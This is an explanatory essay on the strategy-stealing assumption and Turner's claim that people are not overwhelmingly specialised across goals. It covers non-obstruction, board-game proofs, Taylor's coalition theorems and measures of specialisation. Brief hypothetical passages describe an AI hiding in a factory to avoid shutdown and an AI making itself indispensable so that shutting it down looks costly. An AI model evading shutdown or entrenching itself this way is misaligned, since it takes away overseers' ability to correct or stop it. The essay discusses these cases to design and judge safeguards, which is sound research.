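# Strategy-stealing and how specialised a person can be across goals

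## The claim that people are not overwhelmingly specialised

The strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from AI safety research, holds that for any plan that gains influence for one goal, a similar-sized party with another goal has an analogous plan that gains about as much. In 2021 Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, used the assumption to argue that a person who lives among other agents is not overwhelmingly good at pursuing one goal and bad at pursuing all the rest.

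On Turner's view, if someone woke up with a different goal and tried their hardest at it, they would do moderately worse than at their old one, and this holds for most of the goals they might have had. Take a vet who cares most about the health of farm animals, and who wakes up wanting above all to restore old railways. She will probably be worse at railways than she was at cows, because her ten years of training lose most of their use. But she can still treat cows and spend the wages on track, and she still has her savings, her friends, her health and her ability to read a contract.

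### Goals, plans and what a person can attain

Turner set out the underlying ideas in 2020 with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If the AI is off, the person chooses between two endings, donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses between those two and a third, pancakes, which the person cannot reach alone.

A *goal*, or payoff function, is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by that goal. The *policy function*, pol, takes a goal P and returns pol(P), the plan the person would follow if P were their goal. The person's *attainable utility* for P is the payoff they can expect, as measured by P, when they follow pol(P). Their *attainable-utility landscape* is a graph of their attainable utility over all the goals they might have had. The table gives invented payoffs for the game, for an AI that always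 heads for pancakes.

| The person's goal | Payoff for donuts | Payoff for dogs | Payoff for pancakes | Attainable utility, AI off | Attainable utility, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut-lover | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dog-lover | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pancake-lover | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With the AI off, the dog-lover picks dogs and scores 10, while the pancake-lover settles for donuts and scores 5. With the AI on, everyone gets pancakes, regardless of what they wanted. Attainable utility across the three goals changes from 10, 10, 5 to 1, 0, 10. The new landscape has a *spike*, a narrow set of goals for which attainable utility is far higher than for the others.

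People sometimes pick the wrong ending in real life, though not in a game this simple, and pol has to account for that. Turner described pol(P) as the person's best plan for P, but he also meant the policy function to reflect the person's cognitive abilities. "Best" therefore has to mean the best plan this person would come up with, so a cleverer person facing the same world has a different landscape.

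Heitzig and Potham (2026) use the same construction in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which designs an objective for AI systems that look after human power. Their AI models how people with limited rationality would behave under each goal they might have, but forms no beliefs about which goal they really have. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, and replace attainable utility with the probability that the person reaches one of those states, discounted for delay. That number runs from 0 to 1 for every goal, so abilities at different goals can be compared on a common scale. Turner's payoff functions have no such scale. Doubling every payoff in the dog-lover's row doubles the height of the landscape at that point, although the person can do exactly what they could do before. Any claim about spikes therefore needs an agreed scale.

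### Non-obstruction and its baseline

Turner's purpose was to explain what people gain from an AI that lets them correct it. Designers do not know precisely what they want, so an AI that serves one exact goal is a gamble on having written down the right one. He looked instead for a property that would hold across a whole set S of goals that people might turn out to have. He called it *non-obstruction*: switching the AI on leaves a person no less able to reach any goal in S. Write V_P(pol(P), on) for the person's attainable utility for P with the AI on, and V_P(pol(P), off) for the same thing with the AI off. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S when

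V_P(pol(P), on) ≥ V_P(pol(P), off) for every P in S.

Turner allowed a small shortfall so that trivial losses would not count. The right-hand side of the inequality is the situation with the AI switched off, which is the *baseline* for measuring the AI's effect. The inequality compares each goal only with itself, so the problem of scale does not affect it.

The pancake AI obstructs the donut-lover and the dog-lover. An AI that always chose donuts would obstruct the dog-lover, and one that always chose dogs would obstruct the donut-lover, so no fixed choice of ending is safe for everybody in this game. An AI that added pancakes to the person's own menu and then let them choose would raise the landscape to 10, 10, 10. Outside the game, Turner counted calculators as non-obstructive for ordinary goals. He counted an AI dictator faithful to people's initial values as obstructive for most goals,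 because people could no longer steer towards anything else.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned the idea into a formal definition and credited it to Turner. They pair every change in what a person values with a change in how the person behaves, as pol does in Turner's version. For instance, someone who comes to like a chatbot after disliking it may also stop asking it to shut down. Their baseline differs slightly from Turner's. They compare the AI's policy with what would happen if the AI shut down, and by then it may already have acted. An AI that has made itself indispensable passes this test easily, because shutting it down would now do so much harm. Turner's baseline avoids this problem because it assumes nobody switches the AI on at all.

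Turner's baseline needs a time limit. He first suggested about a year, to keep the next transformative AI system out of the comparison, and later, in reply to a reader, a month. He chose these limits to keep the comparison sensible, but they also affect how specialised a person looks. The vet can do very little for railways in a month, but in twenty years she can retrain, save money, and find people who know about boilers. A shorter limit makes a person's ability more uneven across goals, so anyone defending Turner's claim has to say how long the person gets.

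### Flat or spiky

In 2020 Turner drew a landscape showing how well a person without the AI could achieve different goals, such as making paperclips, painting things blue, torture and "human values". The line was nearly flat, with a slight rise at human values. He added that there are probably a few goals nobody can achieve well, because they give almost every outcome a low payoff. He also drew how the line would change after someone switched on an AI that maximises paperclips. It had a tall spike at paperclips and was close to zero elsewhere. He thought most policies that maximise a reward would have this kind of effect. The flat line was an illustration and wasn't based on measurements, and the early discussion focused on what an AI would do to it.

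In 2021, Joe Collman questioned whether the line is flat. He argued that the landscape is probably spiky even before the AI in question does anything, since people may put great power behind a narrow or mistaken target. This matters because, under non-obstruction, the AI must not leave people worse off at any goal in S, including one at which they would have done extraordinarily well without it.

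As an invented example, suppose S contains four goals and an AI would bring attainable utility to 100 for each of them. If the baseline is 50, 50, 50, 50, the AI doubles everything and passes. If the baseline is 170, 10, 10, 10, which has the same total, the AI fails because it lowers attainable utility for the first goal by 70, even though it raises it by 90 for each of the other three. To pass, an AI must deliver at least 170 for the first goal, however much better it could otherwise have done for the rest. Non-obstruction is therefore a modest safeguard when the baseline is fairly flat, but when the baseline is very uneven, it protects whichever goals people happened to be best placed to achieve.

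Turner replied in the comments that an individual in an "appropriately analyzed multi-agent system" will be better at some things and worse at others. He expected strategy-stealing to hold "well enough" for the purpose, and the human policy function to find reasonable ways to pursue different goals, so he thought the landscape "won't be overwhelmingly spiky". He added that his wider view did not depend on this point. He conceded that non-obstruction protects the tops of any spikes that exist, and that designers should aim for something better. He used non-obstruction to understand what people want from an AI. He did not propose it as a rule for an AI to follow, because the landscape is so hard to compute.

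Collman and Turner were writing about different kinds of agent, though neither remarked on it. Collman wrote about what "we" would do by default, which includes humanity's collective efforts and the AI systems it might release. Turner replied about an individual among other agents. An individual can copy the methods of many rivals of similar size, but humanity as a whole has no known rivals of its size to copy. Both could therefore be right, since Turner's claim is about the vet and Collman's is about civilisation.

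### What the claim includes

The claim is that people are not far better at achieving some narrow set of goals than at achieving the rest. People can still be fairly uneven, since talent, training and location all favour some goals. In the game, the person scores 10, 10 and 5 with the AI off, and Turner's reply does not rule that out. The claim depends mostly on how much specialisation counts as "overwhelming", which Turner did not quantify.

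A flat landscape also doesn't require a compromise outcome that suits every goal tolerably. Collman had told another commenter that it would take a miracle for many badly aimed efforts to cancel out into something flat. Turner replied that nobody adds or averages anything. Each point on the curve is a separate counterfactual. For each goal P, we imagine that the person has P and follows pol(P) from the present situation, and we score the result by P. The donut-lover's 10 comes from a world that ends in donuts, and the dog-lover's 10 from a different world that ends in dogs. No single outcome gives both of them 10. A person can have a flat landscape and still be a fanatic in every one of these worlds, provided that the fanaticism works about equally well each time.

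It is less settled how the other people in these worlds behave. Turner's formula describes a game between one person and one AI, with no term for anyone else. Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, considered several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), starting with a team project. How well a team member can achieve their own aims depends on their teammates, who might follow every instruction or sabotage the work. Usually they fall between these extremes, and everyone pursues their own aims as well as they can given what the others are doing. The vet's landscape also depends on other people. If she takes up railways, her score may depend on whether everyone else carries on as before, existing railway societies welcome her, or a property developer who wants the land fights back. A full argument has to specify how other people respond, which Turner's phrase about an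 appropriately analysed system leaves open.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner observed that ability at one thing often correlates with ability at another. A dead agent can do neither, and a faster one can probably do both better. His experiments fit this. He had built agents that were penalised for changing their ability to achieve randomly generated goals, and one of them learned to walk round a box when it could have shoved it irreversibly into a corner. In follow-up work in larger simulated environments, a single random goal was enough to make the penalty effective, which would be surprising if abilities at different goals had little to do with one another.

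The experiments are weak evidence for a claim about people, however, because they measured software agents and tracked changes in ability, while the claim is about levels of ability. Two abilities can rise and fall together while one stays a hundred times greater than the other. Turner also said on AXRP that it is hard to quantify what actions a human has available, and that he did not know how to deal with the problems this raises. The main support for the claim is therefore the strategy-stealing argument.

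### What a full argument needs

Turner made his argument in a few lines of a comment, and nobody seems to have written it out in full. The premise is about two parties with different goals. Turner applied it to a person and that same person with a different goal, who are of equal size because they start with the same money, friends and skills. Getting from there to his conclusion takes several steps, and the list here is a reconstruction.

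1. State the strategy-stealing premise exactly, and find out what people have proved about it.
2. Fix the set of goals, a common scale and a measure of how unevenly attainable utility is spread, so that "overwhelmingly" has a definite meaning.
3. Derive a limit on that unevenness from the premise. Strategy-stealing concerns influence and the landscape records success at goals, so this step needs a link between the two.
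4. Look for the places where the premise fails, and pick out the failures that favour some goals over others. A failure that hurts every goal equally lowers the landscape without making it spiky.
5. Work out what happens when one party's gain need not be another's loss.
6. Allow for mistakes, since a person may have a good plan available for some goal and still follow a bad one.
7. Decide what the result supports, including whether the off state is a fair baseline for judging an AI.

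## What strategy-stealing says and what has been proved

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games, where it refers to a short proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy. AI safety researchers later adopted it for claims about how parties with different goals compete for influence. These claims are much broader than the original result, and nobody has proved them in the form Turner's argument relies on.

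### The proof in board games

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Red tries to join the top and bottom with a chain of red stones, and Blue tries to join the left and right sides with blue ones. Nobody moves or removes stones. The Danish polymath Piet Hein invented the game in 1942. John Nash rediscovered it at Princeton a few years later and proved that the first player can always win.

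The proof starts from the fact that Hex cannot end in a draw. On a full board, either the red stones connected to the top reach the bottom, and Red has won, or they stop short, and the blue stones along their edge form a winning chain from left to right. In a finite game with no draws, no chance and no hidden information, one of the two players must have a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. Nash showed that the second player cannot have one.

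1. Suppose that the second player has a winning strategy, S.
2. The first player puts a stone on any cell and from then on ignores it. The opponent's reply now looks like the opening move of a game in which the first player is second.
3. The first player answers as S prescribes. S is a strategy for the other colour and the other pair of sides, so the first player has to translate it. Hamkins and Leonessi (2022), in *Infinite Hex is a draw*, do this by swapping the colours and reflecting the board.
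4. If S ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player already has that cell. They put a new stone anywhere, and ignore that one instead.
5. The first player therefore always has the stones that S would have produced, plus one more. An extra stone cannot break a chain, so the first player wins.
6. Both players have now won the same game, which is impossible. S does not exist.

*On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives two reasons why strategy-stealing works in Hex. The game is symmetric, so each player has a counterpart to every move the other can make, and an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. In a game that meets both conditions but can end in a draw, the argument proves only that the second player cannot force a win. Noughts and crosses is such a game, and good players always draw it.

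In Go, the strategy-stealing argument depends on the two sides starting level. Black moves first, but either player may pass, so Black can pass at once and take White's place. If neither side starts with extra points, White therefore cannot have a winning strategy. Since the 1930s, however, White has usually received *komi*, extra points to make up for moving second. Suppose that komi is 6.5 points, and that White has a strategy that secures 178 of the board's 361 points and leaves Black with 183. White wins by 184.5 to 183. If Black passes and follows the same strategy, Black gets 178 points and loses to White's 189.5, because White still receives the komi.

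Chess does not meet the other condition. In positions called *zugzwang*, the player to move would rather pass, because every legal move makes their position worse. White cannot safely waste a move and then play as Black would, so the argument cannot rule out a winning strategy for Black. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that a rule allowing players to pass would make the argument work. White would play a winning first move if there was one and otherwise pass. After a pass, Black would face the same position from the other side and have no winning move either, so White could always get at least a draw.

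Even where the proof works, it does not show how the first player should play. In *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) note that explicit winning strategies are known only for fairly small boards. They also settle a question open since 2004 by showing that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee on a 5×5 board has seven stones.

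*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) shows that this difficulty is inherent in the method. Any two-player game without draws can be enlarged by letting the first player begin by choosing which side to take. The first player can win the enlarged game, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy. But choosing correctly requires working out which side wins the original game, and that can be extremely hard. The paper also proves a similar result for a natural family of symmetric games that includes Hex. For the family as a whole, finding a good first move is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, although particular games may be easier.

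This matters for Turner's claim because attainable utility depends on the plan a person would actually come up with. There may be an excellent plan for restoring railways that the vet would never think of.

### Taylor's theorems about coalitions

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, carried the idea over to games in which many players act at once. She wanted to know how much power a coalition can guarantee itself when it has no special insight into the world. Her model is a *unit-sum game*, in which the players' shares are never negative and always add up to one. Each of n players picks an action from the same list. There is also an unknown fact about the world, X, such as where the oil is. Player i then receives a share

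s_i(X, A_1, …, A_n) ≥ 0, with s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1,

where A_1 to A_n are the players' actions. The game is *symmetric* if the players' identities make no difference. When two players exchange actions, they exchange shares as well, and everybody else's share stays the same.

Suppose 75 of 100 players form a coalition against the other 25. The 25 follow a joint policy, which may involve rolling dice. The 75 know this policy but not how the dice will fall. Taylor's Theorem 2 guarantees the 75 an expected share of at least three quarters, whatever X turns out to be. The proof again uses copying.

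1. The 75 divide into three groups of 25.
2. Each group rolls its own dice and chooses its actions by the same policy as the opponents.
3. Four groups of 25 are now behaving in the same way in a symmetric game, so all four have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to one, so each group expects a quarter, and the coalition expects three quarters.

Nobody in the coalition needs to know anything about X. If the 25 have good reason to think the oil is in the north, the three groups that copy their policy will drill in the north too. The coalition doesn't need to be better organised than its opponents either, since members only have to coordinate within their own group of 25.

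In general, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, for a whole number k greater than 1, can expect at least (k−1)/k of the shares. Because k is a whole number, the guarantee rises in steps. For example, a coalition of 77 facing 23 opponents can form three groups of 23, with eight players left over. The opponents expect the same as each of the three groups, so they expect at most a quarter of the shares. The coalition can therefore expect at least three quarters, slightly less than its 77% of the players.

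Small coalitions have no such protection. Taylor built a game in which every player names a whole number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split everything equally. Suppose k is 100, and 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a randomly chosen number. Their number always wins. Each of the other 49 has a one in a hundred chance of naming it, and a player who does so gets at most 1/52 of the total. Together the 49 can expect less than 1%, although they are almost half of the players. Increasing k makes their expected share arbitrarily small. Taylor's Theorem 1 is that for any number of players there is a symmetric game in which any majority can take almost everything. She concluded that coalitions short of a majority can guarantee themselves almost nothing, and that the search for good general strategies should concentrate on majorities.

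A majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, in which gains and losses cancel. One reader of Taylor's work noticed that subtracting 1/n from everybody's share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum game, and he at first took Theorem 2 to mean that a majority never loses a symmetric one. In a counterexample, five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour win, and each loser pays 1 into a pot that the winners divide equally. A coalition of three loses money overall if the other two players choose different colours from each other.

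| The three players choose | Votes for red | Votes for blue | Result for the three | Result for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 1 | 4 | −3 | +3 |
| 2 blue, 1 red | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 blue, 2 red | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 red | 4 | 1 | −3 | +3 |

The three lose whatever they do, even if they see the other two's choices first. Their best option is for two of them to copy the opposing pair, while the third takes the loss. In the unit-sum version of the game, the three have 60% of the players and get exactly half of the shares. Theorem 2 guarantees them half because 60% is more than a half and less than two thirds. Since they get no more than that here, the guarantee cannot be improved.

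Taylor accepted that Theorem 2 is unsurprising, since it gives a majority only roughly its proportionate share. She was more concerned about what copying an action would mean outside the model. The best way to gain resources usually depends on where someone is and what they have. If a neighbour gets rich by selling the barn next to the station, the vet cannot copy the sale, because she doesn't own that barn. But she can copy the rule behind it, which might be to sell whatever developers will soon want. Taylor suggested reading the actions in her games as such rules, which turn a person's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources. She thought it was an open problem how to extract such a rule from someone else's behaviour.

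### Christiano's assumption about the future

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies Taylor's reasoning to the long-run future. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 equal groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by Taylor's symmetry argument people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

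The strategy-stealing assumption is the "if" clause in that sentence. In Christiano's version, the two parties are an unaligned AI and a similar-sized group of people, and the people gain *flexible influence*, meaning money, allies, knowledge and other means that they can later use for any goal. Christiano chose flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can start making them at once.

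The word "stealing" misled some readers. One described a duel in which the slower of two cowboys plans to copy the faster man's strategy, but that strategy is to shoot first, so the slower man is killed before he can copy it. Another reader replied that the assumption is about which strategies exist, and is not a recommendation to wait and see what a rival does. Christiano similarly imagined an aligned AI using whatever method of planning had led an unaligned AI to its strategy, rather than watching that AI and imitating it. The slower cowboy loses because he is slower, so the two men were never equally placed.

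Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the assumption plausible. The long-run outcome depends on what is physically possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. He thought present decisions hardly affect what is physically possible, which depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in only slightly more resources, because astronomical changes take millions of millennia and human decisions shift the timetable by decades. He also expected agents with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, meaning bargains that could not be changed to make everyone better off, though he admitted that bargaining can fail. Agents would then compete only over how much weight each set of preferences gets, which makes the future look roughly like a unit-sum game. A later section covers contests in which the total is not fixed.

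Much of a preference's influence comes from the resources of the people who hold it, and plans for gathering resources are easy to copy. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and put it in a different bank account. It is harder to copy someone who gets ahead by working with people who share their values, because a rival can do the same only if the rival's values are just as common. In a parliament with obscure rules, a procedural trick may favour one set of values and have no counterpart for the others. Christiano thought that a group might still respond by setting up a different parliament, but he was unsure whether this would always work.

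He conceded that there is no "clean argument" for the assumption and listed eleven ways it could fail. He concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for where it fails. He added that a large majority has other options, since it can stop a minority from doing harm.

Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. One reviewer found the post a persuasive case that the assumption is mostly false, and was surprised that Christiano endorsed it at the end. The most detailed criticism came in *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), by shawnghu, a researcher mentored by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The board-game proof concerns two players who take turns, a setting very unlike the future of the world. Taylor's Theorem 1 concerns one specially built game, and Theorem 2 requires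 the coalition to be large and to know its opponents' policies, so shawnghu thinks they support Christiano's assumption only weakly. The remaining support is an intuition about contests decided by a single resource. In the computer game StarCraft, players generally expect whoever has the higher income to win in the end, and they all know roughly how to raise their income without copying an opponent's strategy.

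This criticism is fair. Theorem 2 is sound, but it assumes symmetry, and Christiano and his critics disagree about whether the real contest is anywhere near symmetric. The theorem cannot help settle that, though it does show how much would follow if it were.

### Hubinger's two meanings

Christiano's assumption compares separate parties that compete with one another, while Hubinger considered a single AI system and the many goals people might give it. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), he called a way of choosing actions *value-neutral* if it helps every goal in a set about equally. Suppose people with different goals each hold some share of the world's wealth, and all receive a copy of the same AI. If its way of choosing actions is value-neutral, their shares stay the same. If it works well only for goals that are easy to specify, the people with those goals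 gradually gain a larger share.

In the discussion under the post, Hubinger acknowledged that he had been confusing two meanings of strategy-stealing, as the researcher Wei Dai had pointed out. The first is whether an AI can match the strategies of all the other agents in the world. The second is whether some values would gain at the expense of others if copies of one AI served many different values. Hubinger expected the two to coincide in practice. He thought the first highly capable AI systems would mostly be alike, because copying an existing design is easier than inventing a new one.

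He returned to the single-system meaning a year later in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020). He imagined an AI that faithfully tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, as head of Google, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is far better at making money than at anything else, he may give it more and more power for that purpose, perhaps because competitors are doing the same with similar systems. His other aims then lose out, even though the AI never disobeyed him.

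One meaning can also hold without the other. In an invented example, ten equally wealthy parties have ten different goals, and each has an AI that is superb at its owner's goal and useless for the other nine. The contest is evenly balanced, so each party can expect about a tenth of the influence. But none of the AI systems is close to value-neutral, since each would become useless if its owner switched to another of the ten goals.

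One participant in the 2019 discussion doubted whether value-neutrality makes sense apart from the environment in which an agent acts. Hubinger accepted that some procedures work better for some values than for others, and hoped to avoid those that systematically favour some values. The doubt applies equally to people. The vet may think equally well about cows and railways, but live in a county with ten thousand cows and no railway track. Hubinger also proposed a formula for how evenly a procedure serves a set of goals, a useful starting point for measuring specialisation.

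### From majorities to one person

Turner's claim requires the single-system meaning, with a person in place of the AI. A population of equally successful people is no evidence for it, because each person could be no good at anyone else's goal, like the ten machines belonging to the ten parties.

Taylor's theorems concern players in the same contest. The vet who loves cows and the vet who loves railways live in separate counterfactual worlds, so their shares need not add up to one. The theorems can still apply within each world, but they are of little use to the vet there. Among 100 equal players she is 1% of the total, and Taylor's guarantee starts at half. If the other 99 secretly agree on a number from 1 to 100 in the matching game, she has a one in a hundred chance of naming it, and success would bring her a hundredth of the total. Her expected share is therefore 0.0001, compared with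 an equal share of 0.01. She can copy the others' method of picking a number at random, but that doesn't help her because she doesn't know which number they picked.

The vet does much better if the others are not working together against her. When all 100 players choose independently and by the same policy, each has an expected share of exactly one hundredth, by symmetry. Taylor did not discuss this case, but it follows from her definition. The result is weaker than a guarantee because it depends on how the other players behave.

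The players in a unit-sum game have no goals, and this matters more for Turner's claim than either theorem does. Their shares depend on X and on what everybody does, not on what anybody wants the shares for. If the vet wakes up with a new goal but can still take all the same actions, and other people treat her as they did before, she can gain the same share. In this model her influence is the same for every goal she might have had, and she needs no coalition to make it so.

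That result depends entirely on leaving goals out of the model. In real life, the property developer who fights the vet over railways may ignore her work with cows. Turner's argument therefore needs a separate premise, which can be reconstructed as the claim that how much influence a person in a given position can gain depends little on their goal. Taylor's theorems do not establish this premise. Christiano's assumption is close to it, but he was writing about groups and offered it as an approximation.

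## Measuring how specialised a person is

Turner left "overwhelmingly spiky" without a number, and the nearest thing to a measure is the formula that Hubinger proposed for AI systems in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. He considered a procedure f that takes a goal y and returns a plan f(y), and asked how evenly it serves a set of goals Y:

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y in Y }

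Here V_y is a plan's score under goal y, no-op is the plan of doing nothing, and stdev is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the numbers from their average. A procedure that adds the same amount for every goal has a standard deviation of zero, so it is perfectly value-neutral.

A person's policy function also takes a goal and returns a plan, so pol can take the place of f:

stdev { V_P(pol(P)) − V_P(no-op) : P in S }

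The AI stays off throughout, and no-op now means the person does nothing. The difference inside the brackets is what the person's own efforts add.

### Unevenness and impact

Hubinger adapted his formula from *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the penalty that Turner used in his experiments with software agents. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define it as an average over a set of extra goals R:

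penalty = average of | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no-op) |

Q_R(s, a) is how well the AI could do at goal R if it took action a in situation s and then pursued R as well as possible. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the measure penalises an increase in ability as much as an equal decrease. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains why increases are penalised too. Suppose an AI predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would leave it far more able to pursue other goals than shutdown would, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from hiding.

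Two invented changes in the vet's life show how the formulas differ. Suppose S contains five goals. An inheritance raises her attainable utility by 0.1 for each goal, while a diploma in railway engineering raises it by 0.5 for railways and does not change it for the other four. The average absolute change is 0.1 in both cases, but the standard deviation of the changes is zero for the inheritance and 0.2 for the diploma.

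Hubinger's first version of the formula also had absolute values, and Turner pointed out that they don't belong there. With them, a procedure that raised half of the goals by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3 would have been rated perfectly neutral, because all the changes are the same size. Without them, its standard deviation is 0.3. As Heitzig and Potham observe, AUP also tracks the AI's own abilities. An AI can keep its own options open without doing much for anyone else's.

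### Spikes and holes

The standard deviation has its own weakness as a measure of whether someone is far better at a few goals than at the rest. The table shows three invented people's attainable utility for five goals, with the value of doing nothing set to zero.

| Landscape | Attainable utility for the five goals | Standard deviation | Highest value ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.013 | 1.04 |
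| Spike | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 | 9 |
| Hole | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.32 | 1 |

The standard deviation separates the nearly flat landscape from the other two, but it is the same for the spike and the hole. The person with the hole is a capable generalist who is hopeless at one thing, which is consistent with Turner's claim. The ratio of the highest value to the median (the middle of the five values when sorted) is 9 for the spike and 1 for the hole.

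The standard deviation of a spike also shrinks as the list of goals gets longer. If the person with the spike scores 0.10 at 99 other goals instead of four, the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.08. On that measure they look less specialised, although the ratio of their best score to their typical score is still 9.

One exceptional talent is enough to make the ratio large. This is reasonable for Turner's purpose, because non-obstruction protects every goal in S, including the one the person is exceptionally good at. The ratio also depends on where zero is set, which is more of a problem. Suppose that each goal in the spiky landscape had a value of 0.05 even if the person did nothing. Their efforts would then add 0.85 for the best goal and 0.05 for each of the others, so the ratio would be 17, but the standard deviation would still be 0.32.

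The zero therefore has to be chosen carefully. Turner and colleagues faced a similar choice for AUP. They could compare an action with the starting situation or with what would have happened without the AI's actions. They rejected the starting situation because it would penalise an AI for changes that happen anyway, like the movement of a clock's hands. The same reasoning applies to the vet. If cows sicken without her and she keeps the herd as healthy as it is today, she gets no credit unless we compare the result with what would have happened if she had done nothing.

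How large a ratio should count as overwhelming depends on what the ratio is used for. Suppose an AI would raise a person's attainable utility to the same level for every goal. To be non-obstructive, it has to match the person's best score, which means multiplying the median score by the ratio. The nearly flat landscape requires a gain of 4%, while the spike requires a ninefold gain. The cut-off can then be the largest gain that designers could reasonably ask of a helpful AI. A cut-off of five is workable, though nobody has argued for it, and someone who expects more of AI could set it higher.

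### A common scale

This arithmetic is meaningless unless 0.5 for cows and 0.5 for railways are comparable. Hubinger assumed comparable units in a footnote. Turner and colleagues divided the AUP penalty by the AI's total ability across the extra goals, because the absolute size of those numbers is arbitrary. This fixes the overall scale but not the scale of one goal relative to another, so a goal with payoffs a thousand times larger than the rest would still dominate the total. In their experiments, they avoided the problem by drawing every random goal's payoffs from between 0 and 1.

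Economists and philosophers have the same difficulty when they compare how strongly different people want things. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines several ways of putting such preferences on one scale. The simplest scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The article tentatively recommends a method that gives everybody's payoffs the same variance.

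The choice between these methods can turn a flat landscape into a spiky one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Each of four goals gives 500 outcomes a payoff of 1 and the other 500 a payoff of 0. A fifth goal gives one outcome 1, one outcome 0 and the remaining 998 outcomes 0.5. The person can bring about the best outcome for any of the five goals, and doing nothing leads to an outcome that is worst for all of them. On the best-and-worst scale, the landscape is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. To equalise the variances, we divide each goal's payoffs by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first four goals and about 0.022 for the fifth. The landscape becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 45, and the ratio rises from 1 to 22.

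Much of that jump comes from how finely we list the outcomes. With ten outcomes, eight of them middling for the fifth goal, the ratio would be only 2.2. Of the five methods that *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares, only the best-and-worst scale stays the same when somebody duplicates an existing option. The post notes that this matters less if people already agree on how to weight the options.

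The best-and-worst scale can also mislead, because its scores depend on which outcomes it covers. In the donuts game with the AI off, the pancake-lover would get 5 from donuts, 2 from dogs and 10 from pancakes, but can't reach pancakes. Donuts score 0.375 if the scale covers all three endings, and 1 if it covers only the two within reach. The scale has to include outcomes the person can't reach. Otherwise every competent planner would have a perfectly flat landscape, however few goals they could really advance, and Turner's claim would be true by definition.

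Another approach, from Hubinger's *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, replaces payoffs with a kind of percentile. He ranks all possible plans by how well they serve a goal, then finds the top fraction, q, from which a random pick would do as well as the AI does. The AI's *optimisation power* for that goal is −log₂ q. An AI that matches a random pick from the best eighth of plans has 3 bits, and one that matches a pick from the best 1/1,024 has 10. The spread of these scores across goals shows how evenly the AI serves them. The method fails for goals where many plans tie for best, because narrowing the selection further doesn't improve the result, so Hubinger added a condition to exclude such goals.

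He wanted to compare hard goals with easy ones on an equal footing, which makes sense for judging a planning procedure. But this removes differences in how far a person can achieve each goal, which Turner's landscape is supposed to record. If the vet's county has cows but no railway track, she might choose equally clever plans for both goals and earn 10 bits for each, yet cure many cows and restore no railways.

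Heitzig and Potham's scale, the probability of reaching the goal, suits the purpose better. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* mainly objects that the best-and-worst scale is too generous to views with only two levels of payoff when they compete with more graded ones. The probability scale also avoids this problem, because every goal is either met or not. Its drawback is that someone has to decide how much railway counts as success. It also caps the ratio, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A person with a 50% chance at the median goal cannot have a ratio above 2, and a ratio of 5 is possible only if the median is 20% or less.

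### Which goals count

The vet looks like a generalist if S consists of the health of cows, sheep, pigs, goats and horses, and like a specialist if it also contains fifty goals that have nothing to do with animals. Anyone who chooses the goals after seeing her scores can get either result. For AI systems, Hubinger's post suggests including the values that people might want the system to pursue. The equivalent for a person is the set of goals that they might plausibly come to have. Heitzig and Potham require a broader set, in which every possible state of the world satisfies at least one goal.

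The weight each goal gets matters as much as which goals are included. Hubinger allowed Y to be a probability distribution over goals, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly treats the extra goals in AUP as a random sample from a distribution that the designer picks. Giving more weight to the goals a person is more likely to have can hide specialisation, because people tend to be good at what they care about. If the best goal in the spiky landscape carries 60% of the weight, the weighted median is 0.90 and the ratio drops from 9 to 1, although the standard deviation rises to 0.39.

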